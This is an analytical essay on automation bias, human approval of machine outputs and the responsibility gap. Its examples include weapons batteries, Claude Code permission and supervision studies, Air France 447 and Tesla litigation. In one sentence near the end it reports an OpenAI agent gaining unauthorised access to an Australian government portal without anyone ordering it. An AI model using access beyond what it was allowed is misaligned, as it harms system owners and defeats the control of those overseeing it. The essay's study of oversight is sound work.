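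Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare people who acted with people who only perceived matching events, and found binding of the same size in both. They concluded that binding might come from perceiving a cause and its effect, with or without intention. Consistent with this, the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the flight experiment as evidence that automation weakens people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. If so, the participants in that experiment may have been making a sensible judgement about a button that only set off what the machine had prepared.

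Even a perfect measure of the feeling of control would not show whether someone was in control. In a 2015 experiment by Wen Wen, Atsushi Yamashita and Hajime Asama, people used a keyboard to steer a dot towards a target. When the computer secretly ignored their wrong commands, they felt more in control because the dot went where they wanted, even though it followed fewer of their commands. They had lost control of the individual moves but gained some control of the result, much like a driver with anti-lock brakes.

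People can also feel less agency than their position would suggest. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with machines, describes an experiment in which people who acted under coercive orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. The people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted for themselves. A commander who says the firing didn't feel like his doing may therefore be telling the truth, but nobody should take that feeling as evidence that he wasn't in command.

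The feeling may still matter in practice. According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, researchers have proposed that losing it is one reason operators struggle to take over when automated equipment fails. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who feel more in control perform better, leaving that for later work. Until someone has shown this for a given console, its designers should be wary of trying to increase the feeling, because a satisfying click on the "confirm" key would probably increase it without giving the officer any more information about the track.

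### Taking a machine's advice, and ignoring it

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, studies what people do with that output rather than how they feel about it. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions this bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses its inclusion. The opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, is called algorithm aversion.

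Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a task similar to the officer's. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's features.

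After answering, a respondent usually received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change her answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They also decided at random whether the suggestion would be right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion, but this figure understates how readily they deferred to the adviser. Half of the kinds of suggestion were wrong, so a suggestion should have contradicted the respondent about half the time, regardless of the respondent's skill. If respondents rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they deferred in nearly half of the disagreements.

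The predicted rate of deferring to the AI was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know a little about AI and trust it without knowing its limits. When an AI made a suggestion, people who had got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got every round right.

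These differences are only a few percentage points, and relatively few respondents were at the knowledgeable end of the scale. Switching is also an imperfect sign of automation bias, because switching is sensible when the adviser is right. Still, the experiment supports the modest practice-based claim that people's prior knowledge affects how they use a label. The respondents had one advantage over the officer, because they had to form their own view before seeing the suggestion. The officer sees the label first and may never form an independent view.

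The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people on work closer to their own jobs. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in Italy and Germany first did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 recruiters and bankers in the same countries each chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people. Recruiters earned more if the person they picked had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more.

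Some of the professionals worked without AI, some saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals gave the programs' advice little weight. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair program no more than the generic one. They would have done better by following the recommendations. Bankers using the generic program picked people who repaid 110 units on average, while the people it recommended repaid 120. Recruiters using that program picked people who did 60 sums, against 65 for those it recommended. The gap would probably be smaller in real use, because the researchers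 had built the programs from data on the same applicants. Without any AI, the professionals did about as well as picking at random would have.

But the generic program still affected whom they chose. Professionals without AI had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair program, while the generic program led to discrimination against women and Italians. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

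The advice reversed the direction of people's bias even though they often ignored it, because the generic program shifted choices the same way whenever gender was involved, and small shifts add up over thousands of choices. Nobody could have detected this by examining a single choice. The EU's judges treated a German credit score as the decision because lenders nearly always followed it. By that test, these professionals were making their own decisions, because they rejected the program's advice almost as often as they followed it. Investigators therefore need to look at patterns over many cases, as practice-based accounts recommend, but frequent overrides alone don't show that people are correcting the machine.

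Interviews with 13 of the professionals also fit those accounts. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to overrule a program. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that a University of Washington laboratory experiment also found that people's hiring choices mirrored an AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious prejudice.

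### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Unlike these experiments, a 2026 trial involved a "confirm" key that people press dozens of times a day. Its publisher, the AI developer Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code's traditional safeguard was to ask the user for permission before each action.

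According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

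This comes close to Fischer and Ravizza's test for guidance control, because the screen showed a good reason to refuse and about six in seven testers approved anyway. The result supports the free-will account's claim that a person can act intentionally with very little of the control that matters.

Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so a low score for human reviewers suited its argument. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command destroyed something. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it is also possible that people who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth one. An independent team could check this by randomizing when the dangerous command appears. Even if testers with more at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands, they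 would still miss more than half.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses customer records to compare newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

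Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each step before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is like moving from the "confirm" key in the battery case to a veto, which experienced users do exercise.

If this is right, it supports the practice-based view that people learn supervision as a skill, and Wood's view that someone can keep control without approving each action. But the records also fit other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the two groups may have differed from the start. And not every interruption is a correction. Anthropic had its own AI classify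 a sample of interruptions, of which 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used the findings to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, and Anthropic says it can't read them directly either, for privacy reasons. It acknowledges that the pattern may not hold outside software. People can often test software by running it, whereas the officer can't test a launch before deciding whether to approve it.

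The kind of request also seems to matter. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may be better able to judge them because they know what they wanted, whereas judging an isolated command requires spotting a technical danger. The second explanation would fit Bratman's view that people settle their later conduct by planning, and it suggests that people are more likely to make a real decision when they are asked for approval early.

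### When a review adds errors

An approval rate of 97% could mean that reviewers are careless or that the machine is nearly always right, and it's hard to tell which from the rate alone. Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer in 5 of every 100 cases. A reviewer catches one of the five errors but also overrules two correct answers. She has approved 97% of the answers, and her review has raised the number of errors from five to six.

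| Per 100 cases | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 5 | 4 |
| Correct answers wrongly overruled | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong results in total | 5 | 6 |

The reviewer approves 97 cases and overrules three, so she isn't a rubber stamp. One of the three results she overruled was a real error, but the other two were correct, so there is one more wrong result than there would have been without her. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she would have to catch three of the five errors to outweigh the two she introduced.

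The same reviewer could be useful with a worse machine. Suppose the machine errs in 20 of 100 cases and she still catches a fifth of its errors, which is now four. If she still wrongly overrules correct answers at the same rate, she spoils just under two of the other 80, and the total number of errors falls from 20 to about 18. A reviewer whose performance stays the same can therefore start adding more errors than she removes when the manufacturer improves the software.

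One of the two kinds of mistake is often worse than the other. If the reviewer is an officer and the machine labels missiles, the error she catches may save a friendly crew, while her two wrong vetoes let missiles through. The review was worth having if those missiles were heading for empty desert, but probably not if they were heading for a barracks. An army therefore needs to know how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how many there were. The approval log doesn't show how many errors were missed, which is why planted cases like the dangerous command are useful.

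### What an approval is evidence of

The people in these studies who approved something did it on purpose. A tester who clicked through the dangerous command intentionally cleared a request from her screen. If the command had really run and deleted a database, she would have deleted it, though unintentionally, like the man who spills his coffee thinking it is tea. So Davidson's answer still holds, and approving counts as acting. But the log entry is the same whether or not the person read the command. An investigator therefore can't treat the officer's keypress as proof that she decided the track was a missile.

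A failure to veto is even harder to interpret, since the officer may have frozen or looked away. One way to find out more, based on the Claude Code records, is to check when the supervisor has interrupted before. If she regularly interrupts when something is going wrong, her silence at other times is some evidence that she looked and was satisfied, but silence from a supervisor who has never interrupted is evidence of very little.

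An army could compare the two arrangements by randomly assigning officers to a battery with a "confirm" key or one with a veto, then showing both groups the same recordings with the same number of wrong labels. If both groups stopped equally few of the wrong launches, the confirm key might still prevent a wrong launch when an officer freezes, but it would not be making officers check the track more carefully. The trial should run for weeks, because the paid testers' results suggest that any benefit from requiring a key press could fade as pressing it becomes routine.

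Such a trial would measure how officers perform as a group. If hardly anyone caught a wrong label in 15 seconds, that would be good evidence that the task is too hard, but it wouldn't show that this officer was unable to catch this label, since a few people in most trials succeed.

It also couldn't settle whether an approval that nobody thought about should count as a decision. The judges in the Australian tax case largely agreed on what the official had typed, said and failed to read, but disagreed about whether he had decided anything. Even a recording of every thought the officer had during the countdown would leave that question open. A legislature could choose a rule, such as counting an approval as a decision only if the reviewer has first written down what she thinks the output means. Experiments could then measure how many more errors reviewers catch under that rule and how much longer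 they take.

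## Does spreading agency weaken responsibility?

Suppose an inquiry into the loss of the friendly aircraft traces the shot to the label, the 15 seconds, the training course, the factory settings and the crew's habits, and lists 40 people who contributed to at least one of them. The pilot's widow reads the findings and asks who will answer for his death. If the investigators reply that all 40 people and the software contributed, she may reasonably conclude that nobody will answer for it.

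### The argument for a gap

Matthias named the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that learning machines upset the usual way of deciding who is responsible for a device. Normally the manual sets out what the device will do, and an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

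Matthias imagined a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because the system learns by trial and error.

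Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and a system that really chooses for itself can choose what they never intended. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
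- The commanding officer can answer for a shell that lands off target. But if the weapon picks its own targets, she would be answering for decisions she did not control.
- The machine can't be punished unless it can suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Together, Matthias and Sparrow give roughly this argument:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
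2. Some machines learn or choose for themselves, so nobody who builds or uses them has enough control over what they do in a particular case.
3. So it is unfair to hold any of those people responsible for it.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Sparrow added that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He thought an army owes its enemies at least that much respect, and owes their relatives an explanation. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias did not call for a ban, because he thought society could no longer do without learning machines.

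Sparrow's conclusion does not cover the battery as it stands. He compared existing weapons to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a miss. If the battery's software applies fixed criteria, premise 2 is probably false in this case, because engineers could have found out which friendly aircraft it would mislabel by replaying recordings of them. If nobody did so, someone may have been negligent.

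Premise 2 is doubtful even for machines that learn. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he called this a different point. He also thought that knowing how often a machine fails was no help, because it guarantees nothing about a single case. But a drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit either. Someone who knows that a machine mislabels three in every 100 aircraft, and uses it where a mistake kills people, has control over whether to take that risk.

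The same reply applies to Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Children make real choices in battle, so the adults who send them don't fully control them, and the children are too young to be held responsible for what they do. Most people would still blame the adults who armed them.

The remaining harms, which nobody had reason to expect even after careful testing, look more like ordinary accidents. Matthias says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost.

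### What each account says about the premises

Intention-based accounts of agency can accept every premise of the argument, because its subject is responsibility. But they do identify someone whose responsibility can be investigated. By the accordion effect, the commander who switched on automatic mode shot down the aircraft, even though he could not have predicted that particular shot.

Free-will accounts accept premise 1 but deny that premise 3 always follows from premise 2, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that there is a responsibility gap only where nobody meets the tracing condition.

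The law often rejects premise 1 when deciding who should pay, as with the keeper of an escaped tiger, but mostly keeps it when deciding whom to punish. California's AB 316 also stops companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Practice-based accounts challenge the word "enough" in premise 1. For Strawson and Barnes, what people demand of one another partly determines how much control is enough. People don't first measure someone's control and then decide whether to hold her responsible. Accounts of distributed agency add that the programmer and the commander, who are considered one at a time in the argument, might have had enough control together even if neither had enough alone.

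### If everyone acted, who answers?

Distributed accounts avoid the argument, but they may make responsibility harder to assign. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, challenges the view that technology is only a tool, but quotes the philosopher David Gunkel on its practical advantage: it assigns accountability in a familiar way. Anyone who rejects that view needs another way to decide who is responsible for what.

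The most obvious fear is that spreading agency dilutes blame. If 40 people share the blame for a death equally, each deserves a fortieth of it, which is too little to justify much resentment. Each can also blame the other 39, and a manufacturer with good lawyers will do this more effectively than an officer who has no lawyer.

The claim that the contributions can't be separated at all raises a more serious difficulty. A court that wants to hold people to account in proportion to what they did needs to know what each of them did. If the officer, the console and the label produced the shot together, and no part of it was the officer's alone, there seems to be nothing to measure. Including the machines makes this worse, because if speed bumps and radars also act, finding that something acted no longer identifies anyone who could apologise, pay or change.

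Several people can often each be fully responsible for the same act, but some of this worry depends on treating responsibility as a fixed quantity that they have to divide. If two thieves steal a piano that neither could have moved alone, each is guilty of the whole theft, and a third thief would not reduce their guilt.

But the thieves both meant to steal the piano, whereas nobody at the battery meant to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Suchman's reply, that people must answer for how they arrange things, is more useful in this case. The people who left the degree of certainty off the screen can answer for that choice, even if nobody can work out how much it contributed to the shooting. An investigator needs to know what each person ought to have done and whether they did it.

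If all 40 people did their jobs properly, however, finding out what each of them did will not identify anyone to blame. Suchman's reply would fail if "distributed" meant that their decisions can't be told apart, because there would be no separate choices for people to answer for, but her account does not require that meaning.

### The moral crumple zone

The other reply is that the usual alternative, blaming only the last human involved before the accident, is unjust. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

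One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without that reading, the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft went into a mode in which the software no longer prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

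The pilots made a basic mistake, but the design of the aircraft made it hard to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying.

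The official investigators listed equipment, training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish also blames American certification standards, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so only the crew could be said to have failed. This is why she thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat: under such standards, pilots can end up with the blame without anyone deciding to blame them.

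Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, and much of her evidence is news coverage, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. She suggests this was partly because months of inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong.

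A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, and both said they would appeal.

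The appeal judges explained the crash by an arrangement and still held someone responsible, which is good evidence that spreading agency is compatible with responsibility. It is less clear that they chose the right people. Holding the companies "solely" responsible seems too strong for a crash in which a pilot held the nose up through a stall. Companies also can't go to prison, and Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. For him, the court had moved responsibility from the dead pilots to two organisations without holding any living person responsible.

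### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested the pattern experimentally in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver that can intervene, and either can be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

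The battery resembles the second kind of case, since the software mislabelled the track and the officer didn't stop it. If people judge her as they judged the drivers, they will partly discount the software's mistake and put more of the blame on her. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers. But their participants read short invented stories, while a jury hears days of evidence about how the machine works and what its maker knew.

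A Florida jury heard such evidence in *Benavides v Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

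The jury put compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's third came to about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to roughly $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

The division of fault fits the experiments, because the human got the larger share. The damages don't fit them, because the jury also wanted to punish Tesla. The verdict also shows how a court can divide what is indivisible on distributed accounts. If the plaintiffs were right that the crash needed both an inattentive driver and a car that didn't stop, it would be odd to say McGee caused two-thirds of it. The percentages express how badly each side failed in its duty to other people. They are rough, and another jury might have split the fault evenly, but judgments of fault are imprecise in general.

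In some cases, nobody is obviously in control. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and nobody is said to have ordered it. Under an intention-based account, we can't name anyone who meant the agent to do this, but we can ask who set it running and for what purpose. Under a free-will account, we would ask whether anyone understood what the agent might do and knew they would have to answer for it. If the company that runs an agent always answers for it in public, people know whom to ask, but not whether anyone inside the company could have prevented what the agent did.

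### A person to whom accountability attaches

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) want states to settle this before a weapon is used. They give the person controlling the weapon three jobs. She must be a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, and a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. She must also be an "accountability attractor", with enough control over the weapon for a court to convict her if what it does breaks international law.

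War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander whose weapon attacks a school can say that he could not have foreseen it. The programmers can say that nobody could test the weapon for every battlefield, and the people who approved it can say that they played only a small part.

Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not happen without the order. To rely on such an order, she has to be confident that the battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. That is much harder in a crowded city than in an empty desert, and it gets harder the longer a weapon circles in search of a target.

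Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay for the damage regardless of fault is not enough. Compensation repairs harm, while criminal law condemns a wrong, and in their view neither can replace the other. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

A government could easily treat the "accountability attractor" as merely someone to blame, and write an officer's name on a form. That would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want the person held responsible to have enough control for a conviction to be just. They warn that a person supervising very fast weapons may have only the illusion of control. By default, they would require higher levels of human control over selecting and attacking targets, and would allow less only where states agree that it is enough for a particular weapon and use. They think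 supervision with a veto may be enough for systems like Iron Dome that shoot down incoming munitions.

States might adopt only the easier half of the proposal, naming a responsible person without giving her enough time, information and authority. Giving her these may require a slower weapon, but without them the regulation would make her a moral crumple zone. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a different approach called "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to accept responsibility for what the machines do.

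A general who knows he will have to answer for a weapon can demand better tests or refuse to deploy it, which is a clear advantage over blaming the officer at the console. Blaming the general is also less unfair because he agreed to it. But agreeing to take the blame for a killing doesn't make someone guilty of it, so the agreement is a better basis for resignation or an apology than for prison. It may not satisfy the relatives either. Sparrow thought they were entitled to know the reasons for a death as well as who was responsible, and a general who signed in advance may have no reasons to give them.

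Holding a named person responsible can therefore protect victims or just give someone the blame, depending on what that person could have done. The officer who had only 15 seconds and a label is a poor choice, since punishing her would change little for the next officer at the same console. The commander is a better choice if he saw the error reports and could have changed the settings.

Even real control doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. Captain Rogers himself authorised firing on the Iranian airliner, and no court tried him or his crew. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, people could no longer claim that the machine decided, but they could still claim an honest mistake.

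### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether wider explanations reduce blame. They could describe the same accident to two groups, telling one mainly about the officer and the other also about the screen, the training and the settings. Participants would rate the blame each person or organisation deserves on separate scales, because percentages that must add up to 100 would hide any change in the total. If the second group blamed every person and organisation less than the first did, the worry about dilution would be correct, at least as a prediction. If it blamed the officer less but the commander and the manufacturer more, the wider explanation would have shifted blame to others.

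Finished investigations could provide evidence from real cases. Researchers could compare similar accidents in which one inquiry looked only at the operator and another looked at the whole organisation, and count those who had to pay, explain themselves or change something afterwards. They would also need to record whether any named individual was among them, since Marinho's complaint was that none was.

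The same records could show how large Matthias's gap is. The relevant cases are accidents in which everyone tested, warned and supervised as they should have, but a learning machine still did harm that nobody had reason to expect. If such cases are rare, further investigation would find someone responsible in most supposed gaps. If they become more common as machines learn more while in use, Matthias was right that the gap would grow.

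None of this would show whether premise 1 is true. Someone who thinks a general should go to prison for a killing he could not have foreseen, because the victims deserve a culprit, disagrees with Sparrow about fairness. The law often makes people pay for harm they didn't control but usually punishes them only for what they did. This rough compromise seems reasonable. Under it, the pilot's widow could receive compensation and a full explanation even if nobody deserves prison, but the state would have to keep investigating after paying her.
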